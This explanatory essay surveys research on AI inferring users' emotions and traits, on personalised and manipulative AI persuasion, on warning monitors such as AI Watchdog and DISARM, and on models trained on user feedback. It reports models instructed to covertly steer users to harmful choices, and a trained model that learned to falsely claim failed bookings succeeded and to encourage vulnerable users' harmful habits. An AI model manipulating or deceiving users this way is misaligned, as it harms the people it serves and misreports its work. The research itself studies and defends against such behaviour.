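Most chatbots have only users' words to judge their state from. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' judgements of emotion with the writers' own. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts.

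The models did better than the people, although neither did well. Average F1 was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these. The models scored higher because their recall was higher. Averaged over the emotions, they found 50% of those the writers had marked, compared with 29% and 24% for the two groups of readers. Only 38% of the emotions the models named were ones the writer had marked, about the same as for the human readers.

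The models' labels also agreed with one another more than the human readers' labels did. A company that checked one model's labels against another's would therefore overestimate their accuracy.

Systems may do better in some chats, because telling a pleased customer from an annoyed one is easier than choosing among 28 labels. Newer models may be better at both tasks. A chatbot can also ask a question when the user's state is unclear, which readers of an old post cannot do. The writers' own labels are an imperfect ground truth, because they were labelling posts up to a year old and choosing the emotions each post expressed. Someone who wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day might have marked joy. Barrett and colleagues point out that self-reports can also be wrong because some people are unaware of an emotion or can't put it into words.

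### Personality and background

A system can use a guess about a user's personality, which is a trait rather than a passing state, to choose which approach to try first. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Most studies of such guesses use a self-report questionnaire as the ground truth. Researchers measure how well the guesses match the questionnaire results with a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

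Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of interviews with 518 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between the models' trait scores and the participants' own answers was 0.25, for conscientiousness. The scores were inaccurate even though repeated runs produced very similar results. Longer transcripts improved accuracy only modestly.

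*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. The average score from seven commercial models agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know them usually do. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study had more than 160 participants but did not test the models against the participants' own friends or relatives, so the comparison relies on benchmarks from other research.

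Several differences could explain the gap. Diaries recorded over many days may reveal more than one interview about a difficult time, and averaging seven models cancels some of their individual errors. Zhu and colleagues also used a questionnaire with only ten items, and its imprecision would lower any correlation. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that large language models did worst without task-specific training, and that agreement with self-reports rose with customisation. A company with its own data might therefore do better than these models.

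A system can also learn more by steering the conversation. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation between personality guesses and questionnaire scores of 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out relevant information, but 0.22 in a more natural chat. The guesses therefore accounted for about 19% and 5% of the variation in scores, respectively (the squares of the correlations).

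*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between personality scores from a guided chat and those from a longer questionnaire. Participants rated the two methods as equally accurate, at about four out of five, even though their scores for agreeableness and extraversion differed significantly between the two. A user's belief that a profile is accurate is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

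Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 users and trained small classifiers to sort people into three levels of each trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases, though not all. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of 40% would become about 58%. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that predictions from real ChatGPT histories reached at most 61% accuracy, that longer histories helped, and that conscientiousness was hard to predict.

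In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users directly described themselves, and had the open model Llama-3.3-70B guess the users' demographics from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

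The model was less accurate for some groups than the averages suggest. It misidentified half of the women as men, and it correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. It also assigned about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found that it treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It was therefore likely to get both gender and nationality wrong for a Pakistani woman who asked about code in good English, although the same assumptions gave correct answers for many other users.

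### A model's own picture of its user

A chatbot may act on a guess about its user without stating it, so some researchers look for the guess in the model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents the text of a conversation as a list of thousands of numbers, h. A linear probe has a list of weights w and a constant b for each possible answer, such as each age group. It computes w · h + b for each answer and picks the answer with the highest result. Researchers set the weights using conversations with known labels, then test the probe on others.

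Chen and colleagues built their probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner. Beside the chat, it displayed the probes' estimates of how the open model Llama-2-Chat represented the user's traits, such as her age or education. Users could correct an estimate, and the software would shift the model's internal activity towards the correction, in the same way that removed direct flights from the advice about Hawaii.

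The probes scored 94% to 98% on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. Garg challenged those scores with a classifier that relied only on wording and identified age 98% of the time and gender 92%. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's role-play and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the first model's writing style. Garg notes that the comparison does not show that Llama-2-Chat lacked an internal representation of its user.

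Real conversations contain fewer clues about users than role-play does. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on introductions in which users either stated an attribute, such as race, or gave no demographic information, and the probes reached 100% accuracy in three open models. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built similar probes and tested them on natural conversations. The probes' F1 fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4, which suggests that recognising a stated attribute is different from inferring it from ordinary questions.

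Holmov and colleagues instead used the model's own answers about the user as the ground truth. They gave the model a conversation, followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They compressed the model's internal activity into 128 numbers and passed these to a second copy of the model, which was not given the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave similar answers. Probes trained on the 128 numbers reached an F1 of about 0.67 on natural conversations.

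That score measures how well researchers can read the model's belief about the user, not whether the belief is correct. If the model mistakes a woman for a man, a perfect probe will output "man". A dashboard should still show the mistaken belief, because it affects the model's replies. Holmov and colleagues found, for instance, that altering a model's belief about a user's intentions changed whether it refused the same harmful request. Their control was imprecise, however. In one model, they could reverse 78% of its answers about a chosen attribute, but 37% of its answers about other attributes also changed.

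Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from the model's internal activity. The decoders were more accurate than asking the model directly. The researchers warn that a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

### Whether a noisy signal is enough

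Critics of emotion recognition conclude from results like these that the technology is unsound. According to Scientific American, it detects physical movements and treats them as equivalent to their psychological meaning. If so, a product sold to detect customers' anger actually detects scowls. The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites similar doubts about the science. These criticisms are a strong objection to making decisions about a particular person, such as a job applicant, based on her expression.

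Limited accuracy in reading emotions is weak evidence that the technology can't manipulate people. Farina argues that manipulation is already possible if a system can recognise some emotions in some cases and link them to behaviour. She also expects accuracy to improve, for example if a system is trained on one person's typical expressions.

The scowling customer shows how a poor signal can still be useful. Even when she scowls, she is probably not angry, so a program that only had to classify her state would be right most often if it always chose "not angry". Suppose the program can also offer an apology, which gains the company 10 points if she is angry and loses it 1 point if she is not. Without this signal, apologising loses 0.45 points on average. After a scowl, it gains about 1.3. The program should therefore apologise when she scowls, even though she will not be angry four times out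 of five.

A company may not need to know what its customers feel. It can record which pauses, phrases or expressions come before a sale, and use sales as the ground truth. This avoids much of the problem of verifying what someone feels, but a pattern learned from one group of customers may fail with another, for the reasons Barrett and colleagues give.

A system probably has to read a user more accurately to sustain a deception than to time an apology well. *Language Models Model Us*, an online essay, argues that a deceptive system needs a good model of what its listener believes, because one implausible statement can lose the listener's trust. A misreading can also spoil honest help, as it did for the participant who began softening her wording with Quan and colleagues' support agent.

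Inaccuracy therefore does little to protect users from manipulation, and it also causes harm. The operator of a sales chatbot can accept many errors if average results improve, but those errors hurt the people the chatbot misreads, and Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that these will often be the same people each time. Errors are more dangerous on a crisis line, where a system that interprets calm wording as a sign of safety could fail to send help to someone in danger.

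## Experiments on whether adapting to a person increases influence

In theory, even fairly inaccurate readings of users can make a chatbot more influential. To test whether adapting to people changes what they believe or choose, researchers randomly assign participants to different systems and compare the results. Some of these experiments test static personalisation. Others compare people who chat with a model to people who read a fixed text. These comparisons measure the effect of conversation as a whole, of which live adaptation is only one part.

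### Knowing the person in advance

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to argue more convincingly. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

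When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with human opponents who had no data (95% confidence interval, 26% to 161%). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, but the interval ran from −16% to +77%, so it may have been no more persuasive than a person. Human opponents did not detectably benefit from the data.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the personal data. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 strongly outperformed its counterpart without personal data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −3% to +128%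 (P = 0.07), so the data may have done nothing or may have more than doubled the odds. The comparison with human opponents still stands, but it combines the effect of the data with the effects of all other differences between GPT-4 and a person typing under a time limit.

This experiment tested static personalisation. Both versions of GPT-4 read and rebutted the participants' arguments, so both could adapt during the debate.

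Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of personal data far more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

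The team personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons they had typed for it, to the model's instructions. The other two used those details, along with age, gender, education, party and similar facts, to train either the model itself or a second model that selected its replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. An average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so knowing about the person in advance contributed less than a twentieth of that.

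### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation for the gap is chance. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, and the interval around their estimate includes very small effects. The figures also measure different things. If 30% of people would otherwise reach a certain level of agreement, raising the odds by 49% brings the share to 39%, which is a large change but well below a 49% increase in the share itself.

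The conversation format may also affect how much personal data helps a model persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants discussed their own opinions, so even a model without personal data could learn why someone held a view by talking to them. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued a randomly assigned side, so their arguments revealed less about what they thought, and personal data supplied in advance may have helped more. Neither team tested this explanation.

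Experiments with single messages fit this explanation reasonably well. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages that matched readers' psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. The model learns nothing from a reader's reactions when it sends only one message, so it can personalise that message only with information it already has. But Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological traits, while Salvi and colleagues supplied only demographic facts and political affiliation, and that could explain the difference just as well.

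Tailoring helps only if people differ in what persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of eight sets of instructions suggests that, on British political issues, they may not differ much. The model moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the approaches that pay most attention to the individual did significantly worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. People might differ more in what persuades them when they are choosing a partner or a pension.

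### Talking compared with reading

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. This implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

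That advantage is much larger than the effect of personalisation. It is good evidence that conversation persuades better than a short text, but weak evidence about whether live adaptation is the reason. A nine-minute conversation also takes more time than a 200-word message, holds people's attention by making them answer, and leaves room for more arguments. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If a conversation contained ten more claims than the message, that alone could account for the difference, even if the model's replies had not depended on anything the participant wrote.

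Another part of the same project came closer to a feedback loop. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted, from the dialogue so far, how much a possible reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

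A selector like this can respond to a participant's doubts because it reads them in the dialogue, but it might also simply pick good replies that would work on anybody. The replies it chose did contain more factual claims, but only about 1.15 more per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain, so something else about the chosen replies probably mattered more. Researchers could test whether it was their fit with the person by giving the selector another participant's half of the conversation and measuring how much of the gain disappeared. As it stands, the experiment compared a better way of choosing replies with an ordinary chatbot that also read the participant's words.

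When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to concentrate on information when persuading people, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, opinions moved by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model explicitly told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, someone who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has been misled, even if such statistics don't increase persuasion on average.

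### Assistants with something to hide

Political persuasion experiments rarely give participants a reason to care about the outcome. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used decisions closer to the photo-editing case. In the study, 233 people worked with an AI assistant on hypothetical purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with someone. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful responses to emotional difficulties included self-blame.

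A neutral assistant aimed to benefit the user. A manipulative assistant had instructions to covertly push a harmful option, and a third assistant had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful emotional response |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
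| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The article's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one. The gap is large on either set of figures, at about 26 to 33 percentage points. Some of it reflects good advice from the neutral assistant, which moved people to the best purchase in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative one. A group that chose without an assistant would have shown how much of the gap came from the manipulative assistant making choices worse and how much from the neutral one making them better.

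Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. Among those making purchases, 13% of people with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of people whose assistant was also given a list of tactics. The list may have made the ulterior motive easier to notice, and it did not increase harmful switching. An operator apparently needs only to give the model a bad objective, without telling it how to pursue that objective.

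The experiment tested that objective. All three assistants held ordinary conversations and could adapt to what people typed. Sabour and colleagues found that the assistant with tactics varied them by type of decision, using urgency more for purchases and guilt more for emotional problems. A script written beforehand could do the same, so this finding does not show that the assistant chose tactics to suit individuals.

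Google DeepMind ran the largest set of experiments on manipulation by a current type of AI assistant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group turned over information cards instead of talking to the model.

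Like the conversation, the cards were slanted towards one option, which makes them a better control than no information. If the control group had received a balanced account, any difference between the groups could have come from the counterarguments missing from the conversation. After the conversation or the cards, participants stated their opinion again and made two practical choices: whether to support an action in principle and whether to commit money.

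The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, so a reassuring result on health advice in Britain is weak evidence about financial advice in India. How often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Sabour and colleagues' result with the list of tactics is consistent with this. A safety test that only counts guilt trips and false urgency would miss part of the danger, and might also flag a model that people mostly ignore.

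Like Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with a static message, DeepMind's comparison with cards does not isolate the effect of adaptation. The card comparison tests conversation combined with a hidden goal. The comparison between the two sets of instructions tests explicit encouragement to manipulate, and the model could respond to what the participant had just said under both sets.

### The missing experiment

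None of these experiments turned live adaptation off while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Experiments on how companion apps respond to a user's goodbye come close, but they compare different responses to the same signal. This matters because Rosenberg's warning is specifically about the loop in which an AI reads a user's reactions and adjusts to them. The evidence so far would look much the same if conversational AI were persuasive because it is fluent, doesn't tire and can supply many facts, and adapting to the user's reactions added almost nothing.

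An experiment that compares an adaptive chatbot with one that sends prewritten messages can confuse the effect of adapting to people with the effect of answering their questions. For example, a chatbot that sells photo-editing software could send prewritten messages to half of its visitors. A visitor who asks whether the software runs on her phone and receives a paragraph about colour filters will be annoyed. The experiment would then measure how much ignoring customers reduces sales, and that effect is large for any seller.

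A better comparison would let both chatbots answer questions and vary only how they choose the next appeal. In one group, the chatbot would choose a discount, a demonstration or a free trial based on the visitor's latest reaction. In the other, it would repeat, in order, the appeals it had chosen for an earlier visitor. Both groups would then get each appeal equally often and at the same points in the conversation, but only the first group's appeals would depend on the visitor's own reactions. Researchers could test a system that reads faces in the same way, by feeding it another person's expressions in the second group.

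The researcher should also have half of the chatbots in each group try to sell the software and the other half try to help the visitor decide whether to buy it. That would show whether adaptation adds as much to good advice as to a sales pitch. Sales alone would be a poor outcome measure, since the extra buyers might be people who edit photos every day and have a use for the software. Asking buyers a month later how often they had opened it would help to distinguish them from people who bought something they didn't need.

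If a feedback loop gradually finds what works on a person, as Rosenberg expects, the advantage of adapting should grow from turn to turn. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a method that could show whether it does. Participants report their belief before, during and after the conversation. Some of them rate a claim about social media while discussing an unrelated subject, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Their ratings show how much beliefs drift merely because someone keeps asking about them.

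The experiment would have to be large. In a study of warnings, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), changes in belief on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points requires roughly 15.7 × 24² / d² people in each group. Detecting a difference of 3 points, about the size of the advantage of conversation over a static message, would take about 1,000 people per group, and detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 9,000. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would reduce these numbers somewhat, but a trial with 20 or 30 people per group could detect only a very large effect.

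### Tutors that respond to feelings and attention

Education researchers have come closer to comparing a system with and without adaptation, although they wanted to know whether adaptation helps students. The program AutoTutor teaches students through typed dialogue, and its original version responds to what they get right or wrong. *A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2010) compared that version with one that also detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the dialogue and the student's posture and facial features, and responded with encouragement or sympathy.

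In the trial, 84 students had two half-hour sessions with one version or the other. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotionally responsive tutor, but only in the second session. Students who already knew more did not benefit in either session. Sympathy may help people who are struggling but waste the time of those who are not. A tutor that encourages students before they run into difficulty may also seem odd.

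Both versions adapted to students' answers, so the comparison mainly tested the effect of responding to emotion. But only one version made sympathetic remarks, and a tutor that made the same remarks at random moments might have done equally well. The trial of Aura, the program that changed its explanations according to users' faces, left the same question open.

In *NeuroChat* (2025), Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues tested a language-model tutor that used EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, to estimate how engaged a learner was. The tutor adjusted the difficulty, tone and style of its answers accordingly. All 24 participants used both this tutor and an ordinary chatbot.

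Participants were more engaged with the adaptive tutor, according to both EEG readings and their own reports. The reports are more convincing evidence because the tutor's behavior was based on the EEG readings. Learning did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but a trial this small could easily have missed a modest improvement.

More engagement without more learning is a disappointing result for a tutor, but the maker of a companion app designed to lengthen sessions could count it as a success. The result also shows a risk in training systems on users' reactions, since rewarding engagement doesn't necessarily improve anything else. The two trials suggest that reacting to people's states can change how they experience a conversation and can sometimes improve what they get out of it, but they don't show that it makes anyone easier to persuade.

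### Warning people while it happens

If people mostly fail to notice manipulation, a second program could warn them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a monitor, an animated dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when it detects a manipulative message. It looks for five kinds: flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to human feelings or memories, topics slipped in without the user asking, and harmful advice.

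In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot behaved helpfully for most of the 28 turns but was instructed to use one of the five techniques at ten fixed points. At one of these points, it warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Participants could check both hotels on Google.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. Two groups received a briefing on the techniques beforehand, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message as practice. Two other groups received no briefing but saw the dog's warnings during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss a warning and carry on, while the other had to write a reply to it before continuing.

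| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestion | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and practice | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points. The share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected warnings that required a reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some other tasks. Those warnings had no detectable benefit in this experiment, but with only 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant either.

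Participants rarely pressed the button for reporting a manipulative message, and 80% never did. The warnings that changed people's choices did not make them report more messages or say afterwards that they had noticed more manipulation. Perhaps people took these warnings as a reason to pick the other hotel without deciding whether anyone had tried to manipulate them. Participants complied most often with flattering messages, following 77% of the suggestions that came with them and reporting only 4% of the messages.

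The chatbot in this experiment adapted its wording to the conversation, but it used its techniques at fixed turns rather than when participants showed hesitation or fatigue. Participants without protection still followed its suggestions about seven times in ten. Some of them would no doubt have done so anyway, and without a group that used an unbiased chatbot, we can't tell how many. The hotel choice is the clearest evidence of influence, because the hotel the chatbot didn't suggest was both cheaper and better rated.

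In the group that could dismiss warnings, the dog also gave an average of 4.1 alerts per person at turns where the script called for no manipulation, and it missed 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations. Nearly a third of its roughly 13 alerts per person therefore came at unscripted turns. Some of these may have caught unplanned manipulation, but most were false alarms. When the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand, each of them found manipulation in only 2% of the unscripted turns.

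This makes the fall in compliance harder to interpret. A person who has heard the dog bark 13 times may begin to distrust everything the chatbot suggests, even good ideas. The compliance figures cover only suggestions made with a manipulative technique, so a general loss of confidence in the chatbot would look the same as successful resistance to manipulation. Over weeks of use, people might instead start ignoring the dog.

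### Telling people what the agent wants

Smith and colleagues' interface, DISARM, gives users more information. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns users that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in that reply. From then on, a small tag marks each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can click on a reply to see the suspect phrase, an explanation of how it may be influencing them, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows how often manipulative replies have appeared in the conversation.

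The experiment involved 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they had fairly weak opinions about. The chatbot had instructions to secretly steer them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring risky decisions if they had asked about managing money. It considered the participant's latest message before choosing a tactic and backed off when the participant resisted. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, so the experiment tested the effect of the warnings, not of the chatbot's adaptation.

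Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for differences between topics, the warnings reduced the shift by 12.1 points (interval 7.9 to 16.3), a much larger effect than any personalisation has had in the political experiments.

The reduction is more trustworthy than the 15.3-point figure. The researchers steered people towards subjects they had rated unusually low, and such ratings tend to rise somewhat when people answer again, even if nothing has influenced them. The study also had no group with an honest chatbot, so it can't show how far ordinary advice would have moved people. Both problems apply to each group, so neither affects the difference between them. But participants who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them could guess what the researchers hoped to see, so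 some may have reported less change.

Even when they could see the warnings, people challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They argued with its advice about six times as often, and in 40% of their messages they just continued the conversation. People who continued the conversation more often tended to end up closer to the harmful belief, although this may only mean that people who were already sceptical argued more.

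DISARM's interface took its labels from the plan the agent made before writing each reply, a large advantage that a real product would lack. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model given the same task agreed with them hardly more often than chance. The dog in AI Watchdog did better from text because its task was easier. It looked for five fairly blunt techniques, on which human judges largely agreed, whereas DISARM's agent drew on 17 and the researchers had deliberately made it subtle. A company that hides its chatbot's aim from users is unlikely to share the chatbot's plan, so an outside monitor would have to identify subtle tactics from the text alone.

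Warnings also reduced users' trust in the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, belief in the agent's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5, and participants rated it as less reliable, less ethical and less capable. This distrust was deserved, since the agent was working against them. But by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the deception to everyone, participants in both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the warnings. False alarms, which AI Watchdog's dog raised several times per person, would presumably also reduce trust in an honest assistant, but neither experiment included one to measure by how much.

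## What models learn when user reactions are the reward

In the experiments on hidden aims, the chatbots steered people because researchers had instructed them to. A model can also learn to manipulate without being instructed to, if its developer trains it to write replies that users react well to. The feedback loop then runs over thousands of conversations instead of within one, and it changes the model's weights.

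### From a reaction to a reward

Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Users' reactions are free and plentiful, and they come from the people who use the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned such reactions into a reward.

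The team first chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply as its signal of how users reacted. It could have used a thumbs up, the tone of the user's next message, whether the user kept talking, or whether the user came back the next day. It then labelled each reply in a large set of conversations 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. It used these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart.

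A developer can use a reward model to choose among several replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for political conversations, or to train the chatbot to give high-scoring replies more often. Either way, the score reflects whether users liked similar replies but not why.

Suppose visitors to the photo-editing company's website ask whether the software can repair a torn wedding photo. An honest reply says that it can hide small scratches but not a tear across a face, and 60% of visitors give this a thumbs up. A misleading reply says the photo will look like new. Most visitors (80%) know too little about photo editing to doubt this, and 90% of them give it a thumbs up. The other 20% see that it is false, and only 10% of them do. The misleading reply's average is

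0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

The false reply scores 14 points higher than the honest one, so training would make it more common. The buyers find out about the tear after they have given their ratings. The honest reply would score higher only if more than 37.5% of visitors could spot the falsehood.

Now suppose that 98% of visitors can spot it. Misleading everyone would earn a thumbs up from 11.6% of them. But a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart could mislead the 2% and be honest with the rest, which would earn 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%, slightly more than being honest with everyone. The highest-scoring chatbot would still mislead some visitors, and an operator who watched only the average would hardly see a difference.

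### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a model would learn such strategies through training. The experiment is now two years old, and its main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small by current standards. Meta had already trained that model to behave safely, and almost all of its replies were unproblematic at the start.

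Language models simulated the users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been costly and ethically questionable. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different conversation openings across four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes an urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like, and rewards encouragement | To encourage the urge |
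| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but cannot see that the booking tool has returned an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

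The researchers trained the model in rounds, each starting with the updated model from the round before. In each round, the model talked to a sample of simulated users, and the language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Unlike training on paid raters' comparisons, KTO does not need two replies to the same message.

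Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone and it came across new tactics only through random variation in its replies. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act also recognise that a system can learn manipulation nobody intended.

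### One user in fifty

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, and a group who rewarded sound advice. The model received notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

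When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy scored 60.6% in the torn photo example.

The original notes identified the vulnerable users, which could explain how the model learned to target them. To check this, the researchers ran further versions with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" in the earlier notes had made a safety-trained model more careful.

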